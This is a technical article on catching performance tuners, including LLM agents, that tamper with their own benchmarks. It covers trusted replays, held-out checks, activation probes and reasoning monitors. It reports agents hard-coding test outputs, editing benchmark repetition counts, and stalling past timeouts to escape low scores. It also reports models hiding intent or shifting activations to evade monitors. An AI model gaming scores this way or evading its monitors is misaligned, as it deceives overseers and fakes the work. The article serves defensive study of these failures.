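A replay with different traffic can expose a rule that blocks long prompts, but only if the tuner cannot interfere with the replay or access its contents in advance. Engineers might call such a replay a trusted measurement. In tampering detection, however, the "trusted set" is the set of cases where the measurements match the outcome. Checking a tuner for tampering requires both kinds of trust, and they support different conclusions.

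### Trusted runs and trusted instruments

A trusted run is one that engineers know to be free of tampering. The obvious choice is a run under default settings, once someone has reviewed those settings and how the test counts and times requests. A trusted instrument is a measuring tool that the tuner cannot influence, such as a client on a separate machine.

Trusted runs show what untampered measurements look like, so engineers can use them to set tolerances or to train a detector of unusual runs. They do not show whether a new configuration is faster, but a trusted instrument can measure this for the traffic it replays, even if the configuration is unlike any tried before.

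Default settings are a narrow baseline because a tuner is meant to change them. Zhong and colleagues report that, for one model in ServerBench, the best standard server handled one session at a time, while the best agent-built server handled 16. Runs with one session provide little information about what queueing looks like without tampering when there are 16.

A genuine improvement can also produce unusual measurements. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) compares a server with and without speculative decoding. With it, about three-quarters of the gaps between tokens were close to zero, because tokens that the large model accepts together also arrive together. Speculative decoding lowered the median time per output token by a factor of 1.3 but raised the 99th percentile by a factor of 1.16. A detector trained only on runs without speculative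 decoding might mistake the near-zero gaps for signs of a faulty clock.

Engineers can expand the baseline by picking configurations at random from the tuner's search space and measuring them with the trusted instrument. If the tuner's own measurements agree with the instrument's, the run becomes another trusted case.

### A trusted replay, step by step

1. Record the offered traffic at the clients, or at least ahead of anything the tuner can change. The log needs each request's send time, input length and output length. If privacy rules prevent storing the text, engineers can do what Zhong and colleagues did: replace the contents but keep the lengths, the order of turns and the passages that prompts share.
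2. Replay the log open-loop. For chat services, a reasonable compromise is to start each conversation on schedule and let its later turns wait for the previous reply plus the recorded pause.
3. Start each clock at the scheduled send time, which corrects for coordinated omission. If a request is due at 10.0 seconds, leaves at 10.4 and gets its reply at 10.9, its latency is 0.9 seconds. Guindon (2024), in *Coordinated Omission*, notes that running each simulated user in a separate thread, a common recommendation, makes the error less likely but does not remove it.
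4. Stop the clock at the client when the full reply has arrived, and record the arrival of each token separately.
5. Give every failed request a cost agreed before the search, and check the request balance.
6. Keep the schedule, the client, the logs and the scoring code where the tuner cannot change them. ServerBench also rebuilds the finished server in a fresh deployment, so that nothing left over from development can help it.

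The client that sends the test requests needs testing too. *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks* compares load generators on a simulated server that replies without added delay. Set to send 1,000 requests per second, two common single-process tools sent only 146 and 443. At that setting, single-process tools added between 8 milliseconds and 58 seconds of latency, while a tool that spread the work over several processes reached the target rate and added 0.63 milliseconds. Engineers should compare the actual send times with the schedule.

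Liu gives four rules for benchmarks as part of Floor-First Triage, a method for deciding which part of a language-model server to optimize next. The load should be open-loop, the request lengths should be realistic, the server should have reached a steady state, and the results should include tail percentiles. The steady state matters because a server keeps intermediate results in memory. Until that memory fills, the server never has to interrupt one request to make room for another, and it can reuse stored results unusually often. Engineers should fix the length of the warm-up period before the search, since a tuner that controlled it could hide slow requests in it.

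Request lengths vary greatly between applications. Agrawal and colleagues analyze traces from Microsoft's Azure cloud in which the median coding request has 1,928 input tokens and 8 output tokens, compared with 928 and 41 for conversations. They cite earlier work in which tuning for one workload reduced performance on another by up to a factor of two. They assessed 12 published serving systems and found that only three had been evaluated on sufficiently diverse workloads.

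Agrawal and colleagues also warn against dividing latency by the length of the reply. Suppose two requests each wait ten seconds in a queue, then receive a token every 20 milliseconds. A reply of 10 tokens has a normalized latency of 1.02 seconds per token, and a reply of 1,000 tokens has one of 0.03, although both users waited ten seconds for anything to appear. A tuner could improve the average normalized latency by refusing requests with short replies.

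Floor-First Triage also calculates how long the server needs for one step, in which it produces one token for each request in progress. The calculation gives two figures:

optimistic floor = max(memory time, computing time, network time)

no-overlap floor = memory time + computing time + network time

For a model with 671 billion parameters on 16 GPUs, serving 64 requests at once, Liu calculates 19.7 milliseconds for memory, 3.0 for computing and 8.9 for the network. The optimistic floor is 19.7 milliseconds, which assumes the three overlap completely, and the floor with no overlap is 31.6. A measured time of 25 milliseconds is plausible, since some of the work can overlap. A time of 15 milliseconds is below the optimistic floor, so it needs the same investigation as a time below the hardware minimum in SOL-ExecBench.

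The floor depends on the number of requests in progress, so engineers have to recalculate it if the tuner starts refusing requests. It also leaves out time spent in queues. Liu had calibrated some of the inputs on real hardware but had not yet compared the floors with a systematic set of measurements.

### How far visible and held-out scores diverge

A held-out measurement is one that the tuner does not see during the search. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run visible tests, which mostly checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the same features without adding requirements. The researchers then calculated:

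gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Visible scores were close to the maximum for every model, but hidden scores differed widely. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size was a weak predictor of the gap (*R*² = 0.21).

In the most extreme case, an agent that was supposed to write a C compiler stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same search had already produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but it selected the table for its higher visible score.

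But deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked separately but not together, as in a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. A gap between visible and hidden pass rates can appear even when nobody has optimized for the visible tests. A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, using a different test suite, passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. The gap arose mainly because the compiler accepted invalid programs. A gap therefore shows that the visible tests missed something, but not that the agent tampered with them.

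In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues include an earlier study of their own that is closer to performance tuning. Agents optimized 43 programs for graphics processors. The visible score was the speedup of the program alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. In 73.8% of the optimizations, the visible score improved but the hidden one did not. The figure was 46.8% for ten algorithm-design tasks, where the hidden score used more test cases.

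On the graphics tasks, the gap between success on the visible score and on the hidden one grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. The study calls all such cases reward hacking, but that term covers more than tampering. A program can become genuinely faster without speeding up training if it accounts for little of the total training time.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) found much less overfitting. Its agents built machine-learning models for 30 data-science competitions. When the agents split the data and reported their own scores, results stopped improving between 24 and 72 hours. The researchers then used fixed splits, hid the correct answers and scored every solution in a separate container. They report that this raised the average leaderboard percentile by 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, though their results table implies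 slightly larger gains.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues used 10% of the labelled data to guide the search and another 10% to choose the final solution. Choosing the solution with the same data that had guided the search worked almost as well. They conclude that lucky splits and faulty scoring had caused most of the earlier trouble, but they expect that overfitting could still be a problem in longer searches.

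The two results are compatible because the held-out measurements were of different kinds. In AIRA2, the held-out data was a random sample of the same data that guided the search. SpecBench's hidden tests checked something that the visible tests had largely left out. Checking a tuner by replaying another hour of traffic with the same scoring code would correct for luck but repeat any error in the code. For example, if the score leaves out timeouts, it will leave them out of the new hour too. A held-out check therefore needs a trusted way to measure performance as well as new traffic.

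Failing such a check is only weak evidence of tampering. In *InferenceBench*, 34 of 180 runs failed or did not complete the accuracy test and another 18 had server failures, while the reviewing agent flagged 11 runs for violations.

### Whether language models notice when a simulator is wrong

Many tuners that write code test it on a simulator, so a trusted replay on real hardware is extra work. A language model might reduce that work by recognizing which simulated results need checking. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in 13 models. Each problem offered four designs for part of a language-model server, such as four rules for assigning requests to machines. The model could read a simulator's code and predictions, but the researchers had changed one of the simulator's calculations.

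One change gave each pair of graphics processors its own link, although the specification said that transfers share a network connection. This makes transfers look too fast. The error can change which design looks best for workloads that move a lot of data, but may not matter for those that move little.

The 58 problems form 29 pairs. In each pair, the faulty simulator recommends the same design for two workloads, and the error alters the predicted latencies for both. The original simulator recommends that design for one workload but a different design for the other. A model that always follows the faulty simulator's recommendation gets exactly half the answers right.

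GPT-6 Astra chose correctly 95% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 86%. The other 11 models scored between 49% and 67%, although all 13 scored at least 90% with the original simulator. In about a quarter of the responses that identified the error, the model still chose the wrong design. When Hwang and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to check the simulator's code first, it identified the error in 166 of 174 responses, up from 112. Its correct choices rose only from 110 to 119, because it also rejected more correct recommendations.

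These were planted errors that a careful reader could find, and the models were judging other people's designs. A tuner's best candidate may have won by exploiting a simulator error, and the model that wrote it would be reviewing its own work. In the appendix to SpecBench, when agents had to check their own work for reward hacking after each visible improvement, the share of optimizations that improved only the visible score fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on the algorithm tasks. A strong model's doubts could help engineers decide which candidates to replay first, but its approval is not a good reason to skip the replay.

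### How a held-out check wears out

A check that rarely fails on one candidate can fail often over a whole search. Suppose 5% of candidates tamper and the check misses 10% of those. The chance that a given candidate tampers and passes is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. If the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* does so is:

1 − 0.995ⁿ

If each candidate has a 5% chance of tampering and the check catches 90% of those that do, the chance that at least one gets through is about 8% for 16 candidates and 63% for 200. On average, 10 of the 200 tamper, and the check catches nine of them. The tuner selects the remaining one if its false score is higher than the scores of the 190 honest candidates.

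Independence means that whether a candidate tampers, and its chance of escaping detection, do not depend on the other candidates. Real searches violate this assumption. If every tampering candidate uses the same trick and the check always detects it, none gets through. But if one trick passes and the tuner builds new candidates from it, many more will pass. The 63% is therefore an illustration, and the risk of undetected tampering could be higher if the search learns from the check's results.

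If the check is used only once, on the final candidate, a tampering candidate would pass only 10% of the time, even if the search always selects one. This protection weakens if engineers respond to a failure by trying the next candidate in the ranking. If tampering candidates fill the top ten places and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. After a failure, it is safer to find the cause, correct the visible score and rank all the candidates again.

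Using a check repeatedly to select configurations also makes it less reliable, even when nobody tampers with it. Suppose 200 configurations all have a true p99 of 1.0 second, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05 seconds. The lowest of the 200 readings will be about 0.86 seconds on average, but a fresh measurement of that configuration would average 1.0 second.

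### Fresh traffic, limited queries and cost

Some evaluations of AI agents use separate data for choosing a candidate and for the final measurement. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a paper on the software that connects language models to tools, uses one set of tasks to repair candidates, a second to decide which to keep and a third to score the winner once, alongside the original version. *EvoPolicyGym* (2026) uses 16 hidden cases to choose among saved versions of a program and 32 others for the final result. While the agent is optimizing, it does not learn which cases these are or how its program performed on them.

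A tuner could similarly search on Monday's traffic, choose among the finalists on Tuesday's and measure the winner on Wednesday's. Engineers should replay the default configuration on Wednesday's traffic too, because a quiet day would make any configuration look good. ServerBench generates new traffic by changing the random seed, which prevents a server from memorizing the test but keeps the same kind of workload. Engineers can also record new traffic to detect changes in users' requests.

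Held-out checks stay useful for longer if the tuner learns less from each one. Ten pass-or-fail results can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, whereas ten exact latencies can reveal much more about the hidden traffic. Reruns also count as queries. If a check misses tampering 10% of the time and the misses are independent, allowing one rerun after a failure raises the chance that a tampered result passes from 10% to 19%.

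Time and money limit how often engineers can run a trusted replay. ServerBench's final replay takes 30 minutes, after eight hours of development, and Zhong and colleagues give an example in which the graphics processors for the measurement cost $0.83. Replaying 200 candidates one after another would take 100 hours, so it makes sense to run quick checks on all of them and replay only the finalists and a random sample. Replaying 60 randomly chosen candidates would take 30 hours. If none of them show tampering, engineers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all candidates involve tampering, provided the replay would have detected it each time.

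A tuner limited to 16 attempts, like ECO, could replay every candidate in eight hours and use the trusted measurement as its score. The search would then favor any candidate that exploits a flaw in that measurement, so the winner would still need a check that played no part in choosing it.

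## Looking for knowledge of tampering inside a language-model tuner

A trusted replay can take half an hour per candidate. A language model that writes a change has often read the benchmark and worked out how the change will affect the score, so it may already have some of the information the replay would provide. Engineers could look for this information in the model's written reasoning or in its activations.

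### A model that explains its own tampering

Models sometimes write down what they are doing. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks that offered shortcuts. It illustrates the results with traces reconstructed from patterns that recurred across runs. In one trace, an agent has to make a matrix-multiplication program four times faster. It reads the benchmark script, which times ten repetitions and takes the median. It then reasons that changing the number of repetitions would raise the reported speedup, and that this is simpler than rewriting the algorithm.

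The agent cuts the repetitions to two, adds 50 milliseconds to the baseline's time and makes a superficial change to the program. The reported speedup is 5.1-fold, of which Thaman attributes 4.7-fold to the benchmark edits. If the two effects multiply, the program itself runs only about 1.09 times as fast as before.

OpenAI's o3 took shortcuts in 14.5% of performance-tuning tasks, compared with 7.5% to 13.2% for the other three kinds of task. Two Claude models took no shortcuts in any of the four kinds, although both took a few on harder versions of the tasks.

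### How to build a probe for a tuner

There appears to be no published probe for performance tuners, so this design is a proposal. It adapts the evidence probe that Roger and colleagues trained on cases with conflicting measurements.

1. Choose several measurements of the same outcome, such as whether users get answers sooner. These could be the p99 in the tuner's score, the p99 in a client's log with a fixed cost for each failure, and the share of offered requests answered within the SLO. Each measurement is positive if it beats the default configuration.
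2. Collect trusted changes, which engineers have reviewed and a trusted replay has confirmed. Include changes that honestly failed as well as improvements.
3. Collect changes whose measurements disagree. A timeout that removes slow requests, for example, lowers the tuner's p99 but not the client's. Engineers can write some of these changes themselves.
4. Show the model each change, the benchmark code and a description of the load, but no results. Ask it to predict every measurement, and record its activations at the end of the question, before it answers.
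5. Train the probe to separate the trusted changes from those with disagreeing measurements.
6. Score new changes whose measurements all look good, and replay the most suspicious ones first.

The measurements have to concern the same outcome because honest changes often improve one figure and worsen another. Speculative decoding, for instance, can lower the median time per token and raise the 99th percentile. Load shedding during an overload produces faster replies and more refusals. A shedding rule that passes the counting test belongs with the trusted changes. If such rules are left out, the probe may learn to flag any code that refuses requests.

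A probe is useful for detecting changes that falsify every measurement, and for choosing which candidates to test when there isn't time to test them all. Engineers don't need one when a client's log contradicts the tuner's score, because the contradiction already shows that something is wrong.

Suppose 10 of 200 candidates tamper, and the probe catches eight of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the 190 honest ones. Engineers would replay about 18 candidates, which would take nine hours instead of the 100 needed to replay all 200. Two tampering candidates would go undetected, so engineers would still need to replay the winner.

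The training data is expensive to collect. The diamond probe used 5,000 trusted cases and 3,000 in which the measurements disagreed. At half an hour each, 8,000 replays would take 4,000 hours, or 100 hours on 40 servers. At $0.83 per replay, the price in ServerBench's example, the graphics processors would cost about $6,600. A smaller set might be enough, but nobody has tested this for tuners.

Engineers also need the model's activations, which companies that sell access to their models generally do not provide. Engineers could instead run an open-weight model on the proposed changes, but the probe would then measure that model's knowledge of tampering rather than the tuner's.

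### What probes have found in coding agents

Researchers have trained several probes to detect coding agents that cheat on tests. For *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by the model Qwen3-8B at programming problems. In some, the agent could edit the visible tests. The researchers labelled an attempt as a shortcut if, for example, the agent tampered with a test or hard-coded an answer, whether or not the trick worked.

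On problems with editable tests, detectors trained only on successful tricks had AUROCs of 0.133 to 0.650 for recognizing shortcut attempts, so some did far worse than guessing. Detectors trained on all attempts reached 0.962 to 0.998. This supports including failed tampering in the data used to train a tuner's detector, such as a change that hid slow requests from the score but not from the client's log.

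One of the detectors scores every token the agent writes, using activations from two layers, then averages the eight highest scores. This lets it respond to a short suspicious passage in a long program. Combined with other detectors and with features of the finished files, it reached an average AUROC of 0.997 and added 8 milliseconds.

However, in 98.2% of the shortcut cases with editable tests, the agent had changed the test file, which leaves visible evidence. A scheduler that drops slow requests may leave no such evidence, because the tuner is supposed to edit the scheduler file. The 0.997 figure may therefore overstate how well the method would work on tuners.

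Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, used a design closer to the one proposed here. They trained models on programming problems with a flawed test suite. At intervals, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it and what the tests failed to check. They recorded the model's activations before it answered. Because the solutions stayed the same, a probe on those activations could not simply detect the trick the model used most at that point.

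For each question, two other models rated the answers from 0 to 5. The researchers then computed a direction in the activations:

*v* = average activations for ratings of 4 or 5 − average activations for ratings of 0 or 1

The score for a new case is (*v* · *h*)/‖*v*‖, where *h* is the model's activations on that case. Removing these directions from the model reduced cheating and left most of its coding ability intact, which suggests that the model was using the information they carry. But the ratings depend on what the model said when asked, so the directions might miss knowledge that it does not report. A tuner's probe would avoid this because its labels would come from measurements.

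A probe can also succeed by recognizing something other than tampering. Johnston and colleagues trained two models to answer correctly when a prompt named "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it named "Bob". The detectors learned from easy "Alice" questions and had to flag "Bob" cases among hard ones. When the researchers replaced each name with a set of 16, detection became harder on most tasks, probably because the detectors had partly relied on the names.

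Performance also depended on the model and the task. The best detector that could use unlabelled test cases had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. On tasks other than arithmetic, every average for Llama was below 0.8, and many were close to chance. For a tuner, a word such as "timeout" could play the same role as "Bob", so the trusted set should include harmless changes to timeouts.

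*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) has a similar problem with its labels. It fine-tuned one version of each of three models on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then trained classifiers to tell the versions apart. It tested the classifiers on versions trained on a mixture of both, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. Their F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, were 0.76 to 0.95. Since the training labels recorded which version wrote a text, the classifiers may have learned each version's general style as well as signs of cheating.

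A probe could also flag a tuner whose search is merely going badly. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used everyday stories to find a direction in the activations that represents a task going badly. The strength of this direction rose before three models cheated on difficult or impossible coding tasks. In GPT-OSS-20B, however, it distinguished cheating from honest success but not from honest failure, so a tuner's trusted set needs to include failed changes.

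### Reading the model's reasoning instead

Reading what the model writes before it acts requires no probe and often helps. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors given only actions and final outputs do far worse than monitors given the reasoning.

But a plausible explanation might also mislead a monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not explain the difference or give the number of cases.

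Engineers could run the monitor twice, first on the actions alone and then on the actions with the reasoning, and investigate a change if either run flags it. On the same cases, this would miss at most the 19%, although it would probably raise more false alarms.

Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of the exploits by models that showed their reasoning, so a monitor that relied on such rationales could miss the other 28%. The problem may be growing. *astra is hard to monitor* reports that Astra can do much more than its predecessor without written reasoning, and quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

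### Why a detector makes a risky training signal

An obvious next step is to penalize the tuner whenever a detector finds tampering. The tuner can then avoid the penalty by tampering less or by tampering in ways that are harder to detect.

Penalizing a model's written reasoning can produce the second effect. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalizing "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehavior and made models hide their intent. A monitor that read only the reasoning could wrongly indicate an improvement.

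Developers can also accidentally put this kind of pressure on the reasoning. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the reward function and went unnoticed for a long time.

Probes have the same weakness. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could overwrite the tests. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds, and most runs with a simple penalty from a probe or a language-model judge still ended in cheating.

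Under the probe's penalty, the model first found kinds of cheating that the probe had never recognized. Later its activations changed too, so the probe gave lower scores to the same text. Under the judge's penalty, the model added explanations and reassuring test output. The share of cheating answers with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%.

The type of error mattered more than the number. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made random mistakes. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate. Random mistakes give the model no pattern to exploit. With the simulated 90% monitor, cheating earned an average reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for trying to solve the problem.

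The *HACKTRACE* results are more encouraging. When Jiang and colleagues used their detector as a strong penalty, cheating fell from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%, and the detector remained accurate. One likely reason is that they had trained it on the same model doing the same kind of task. Wong and colleagues built their simple probe from other datasets, but they too suppressed cheating when they trained a probe on the task itself. In runs with new random seeds, however, the trained model's activations lowered that probe's scores by an average of 0.32 on a 0-to-1 scale, so a low rate of cheating does not guarantee that the probe still works.

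These experiments changed the model's weights, as CUDA-L1 does. Frameworks such as OpenEvolve keep the weights fixed and select among the programs the model writes, so the model's internal representations cannot adapt to the probe. But these frameworks can still keep programs that the probe misjudges and show them to the model in later prompts.

It is safer to leave the probe out of the score and use its warnings to find and fix faults in the benchmark. According to its safety report, which thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google similarly uses signals from its monitors to harden its systems but avoids training directly against the monitors.

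### Knowing that requests disappear

A model can know that a change removes requests without regarding the change as wrong. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined what agents wrote in 681 runs that two judges classed as reward hacking. In 291 of those runs (42.7%), the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. In another 113, the agent questioned whether the method was valid but submitted the result anyway.

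One of Thaman's reconstructed traces closely resembles a dropped request. An agent must fix failing tests, and the evaluation excludes any run that takes longer than 120 seconds. After checking how the evaluation handles timeouts, the agent writes a database connection that retries for more than 300 seconds and describes this as correct behavior for a production system. The run then counts as incomplete instead of receiving a low score.

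A model's assessment of the same trick can also change during training. Beigi and colleagues describe a model that learned to return an object that compares as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeded. The model considered this a correct solution at step 40 and was unsure at step 80. By step 140, it wrote that the trick did not solve the problem but would pass.

A probe for guilt or dishonesty could therefore miss a model that considers its change legitimate. For a tuner, it makes more sense to probe for the factual prediction that requests will go missing from the score. This probe would also flag honest load shedding, so engineers would still have to decide whether the loss is acceptable.

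They can also tell the model what counts as acceptable. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt that stressed validity reduced reward hacking by 24.4 percentage points for GPT-5.4. The reductions for two Gemini models were 7.8 and 5.0 points, which could be due to chance. A tuner's prompt could specify that every offered request counts, including those that fail.

Prompts and probes don't help if the model does not foresee the loss. The ServerBench agent whose admission rule blocked some long prompts probably did not foresee it. A rule that looks harmless can behave very differently under heavier load.

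Suppose a model writes a rule that drops any request that has waited two seconds. If requests arrive at random and their service times follow an exponential distribution, a standard queueing calculation gives the share that the rule drops:

missing share = ρ(1 − ρ)*E* / (1 − ρ²*E*), where *E* = e^(−(μ − λ)τ)

Here λ is the arrival rate, μ is the rate at which the server can handle requests, ρ = λ/μ, and τ is the two-second limit. If the server can handle 10 requests per second and receives 5, the rule drops about one request in 88,000. If it receives 9.5 per second, the rule drops about 2.6%, which is enough to leave the true p99 with no upper limit.

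A model that tests the rule only at the lower load may not represent the loss at the higher one. Engineers can ask it to predict the missing share at several loads and compare its predictions with replays. If the model predicts almost no loss at 9.5 requests per second and the replay shows 2.6%, it may simply have misjudged the queue.

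## Why simple tuners have no knowledge to reveal, and what can replace it

Engineers can ask a language model how many requests its new rule will drop, though its answer may be wrong, but a hill climber can't answer questions. In the control loop that Atinafu and colleagues describe for SLO-Tuner, each step passes on only the current settings, the best settings so far and the score of those best settings. None of these shows whether users got responses.

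### Testing the assumptions on a hill climber

A hypothetical version of SLO-Tuner has three settings: the batch size, the number of tokens the draft model proposes, and the request timeout. It keeps the original score, so failed requests do not count towards the p99. Evidence probing makes eight assumptions, four about a model and four about the measurements and cases.

The probe needs several independent measurements of the same outcome. Goodput and p99 are computed from the same list of latencies, so engineers would have to add a separate source, such as a client's count of answers. The measurements must also be reliable when nothing tampers with them. A client's count usually is, but the p99 of a single run with 300 requests is less reliable because it depends on a single value, the fourth-slowest latency.

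Trusted cases are easy to find. If a client sent 300 requests, timed each one and received 300 correct answers, the run dropped no requests.

Tampering also has to fail visibly some of the time. An AI that tries to fool three sensors may manage only two. A hill climber doesn't try to fool anything, so it leaves no clumsy attempts behind. But it moves in small steps, and intermediate settings may drop only some of the slow requests. Suppose that 294 of 300 requests finish within 1.2 seconds, and the other six need 1.3, 1.4, 1.7, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.3 seconds. Over a 30-second run, the tuner would record:

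| Timeout | Failed requests | p99 of the rest | Score before hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 0 | 1.7 seconds | 7.3 |
| 2.0 seconds | 2 | 1.4 seconds | 8.8 |
| 1.5 seconds | 4 | at most 1.2 seconds | 9.8 |

Each time the score rises, the number of answers falls. An independent count of answers shows this conflict even at the final setting, so nobody needs a probe to recognize complete tampering from partial examples. Even the intermediate settings look consistent without that count, because the mean and the p99 fall together.

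The assumptions about a model mostly don't hold for the hill climber. It measures the effect of a 1.5-second timeout by running the server, rather than predicting measurements from a description of its actions. It has no internal representation of dropped requests, so it cannot represent partial and complete dropping as similar. Engineers could train a separate model to predict failures from the settings, but a probe would reveal only what that model had learned from the engineers' own records.

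The remaining assumption is that the AI has not learned to evade the probe. This assumption can fail even for a program that doesn't learn, because selection alone can produce evasion.

Another difference is that Roger and colleagues designed the method for cases whose outcomes nobody can check, while a tuner's outcomes often can be checked. For example, if a client counts 300 requests sent and 296 answers received, it can tell that four requests went unanswered.

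### How selection keeps harmful changes

A search can exploit a flaw in its scoring without representing that flaw anywhere. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes several cases involving GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolution. GenProg changes a program's code, runs a set of tests, and produces more offspring from the versions that pass more tests.

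MIT Lincoln Labs evaluated GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains no numbers out of order. The selection rule favored this change because it raised the score, so GenProg did not have to recognize that the numbers were gone.

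Dropping slow requests works the same way, since a request that is not in the list cannot be late. Counting helps in both cases. A test that compared the output's length with the input's would have rejected the empty list.

In another project, the score limited the processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever because sleeping uses almost none. Elsewhere, one program deleted the files containing the correct outputs, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to that program and the other candidates. One candidate can therefore corrupt the scores of the rest, which is a good reason to start each run from a clean state. SLO-Tuner does restart the server for every run.

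Hardware can produce the same kind of result. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used evolution to set the switches on a reconfigurable circuit board. They wanted an oscillator that produced a steady 25-kilohertz signal. One circuit had a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough during the 2-millisecond sample to score well. Similarly, a 30-second latency test will usually miss a stall that happens once an hour.

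Selection can also defeat a check meant to stop it. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. Ofria wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates eventually rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

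Ofria then varied the inputs. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by chance. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing organisms that would have outpaced their ancestors.

Those organisms were programs, so they could evolve a special response to the test. Three numerical settings leave much less room for this. But if a detector's verdict is part of a hill climber's score, the search can still move towards settings that the detector misjudges.

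### Statistical models that predict failures

Model-based optimizers store more than hill climbers, but they can learn only from the results engineers give them. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SCOOT*, use a Gaussian process, whose prediction for an untried configuration *x* is:

predicted performance = *k*(*x*, *X*) [*k*(*X*, *X*) + τ²*I*]⁻¹ *y*

Here *X* lists the tested configurations and *y* lists their results. The function *k* measures how similar two configurations are, τ² is the amount of noise, and *I* is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of the earlier results, with weights that depend on these similarities.

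If *y* contains only p99 values, the formula doesn't use the number of dropped requests. Suppose configuration A served every request with a p99 of 0.9 seconds, while configuration B reached 0.9 seconds by dropping the slow ones. If A had dropped requests and B had served them all, *y* and every prediction would be the same, so no probe of this model could recover which configuration dropped requests.

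SCOOT, which Ant Group uses to tune its language-model servers, adds a second model because some combinations of settings crash the server during the stress test, and these aren't known in advance. It trains this model, a random forest (a collection of decision trees), to estimate the probability that a configuration will run without crashing. The search then considers only configurations whose probability is above a threshold.

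The threshold starts at 0.5. It rises after a crash, to a maximum of 0.75, and falls after every five suggestions without a crash, to a minimum of 0.25. This keeps the search away from likely crashes at first but lets it explore riskier settings later. In tests, the random forest greatly improved the results for chatbot requests, which caused many crashes, but made little difference for classification requests, which rarely caused them.

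SCOOT's definition of a failure covers only crashes, so a server that keeps running but loses 2% of its requests would count as a success. Engineers could train the forest to predict a different label, such as whether more than 0.5% of offered requests went unanswered, so that it could identify configurations that drop requests.

Even so, the forest would have no latent knowledge to reveal, because it would learn about failures from labels that engineers already have and would report its estimate directly. It would be useful because it could predict failures at untried settings without running a stress test, which takes five to ten minutes.

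### Knowledge in evolutionary code search

When a language model writes the candidates, knowledge of tampering could exist in the model but not in the selection rule. The rule only compares scores, so it treats a deliberate trick and a lucky edit alike.

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs to solve mathematical problems, illustrates that a search may need little knowledge to succeed. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that its language models were very simple and had no advanced knowledge of the mathematics. He attributed its creativity to "hill climbing in the code space".

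FunSearch nevertheless produced programs that exploited its evaluator. Some altered their input arguments or returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones. In another case, FunSearch found the correct answer in the computer's memory and replaced it with one that was easier to match. Novikov's account does not establish whether the language model planned any of these tricks.

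A harmful program can also develop through several harmless edits. One call to the model might add a timeout, a later call might shorten it, and another might remove the retries. The model doesn't have to predict during any of these calls how many requests the edits will drop in total, so a probe applied to each edit could miss the harm. Engineers should also show the model the finished program and ask how many requests it will drop. The answer would show what the model can work out from the whole program, but not what it knew while writing each part.

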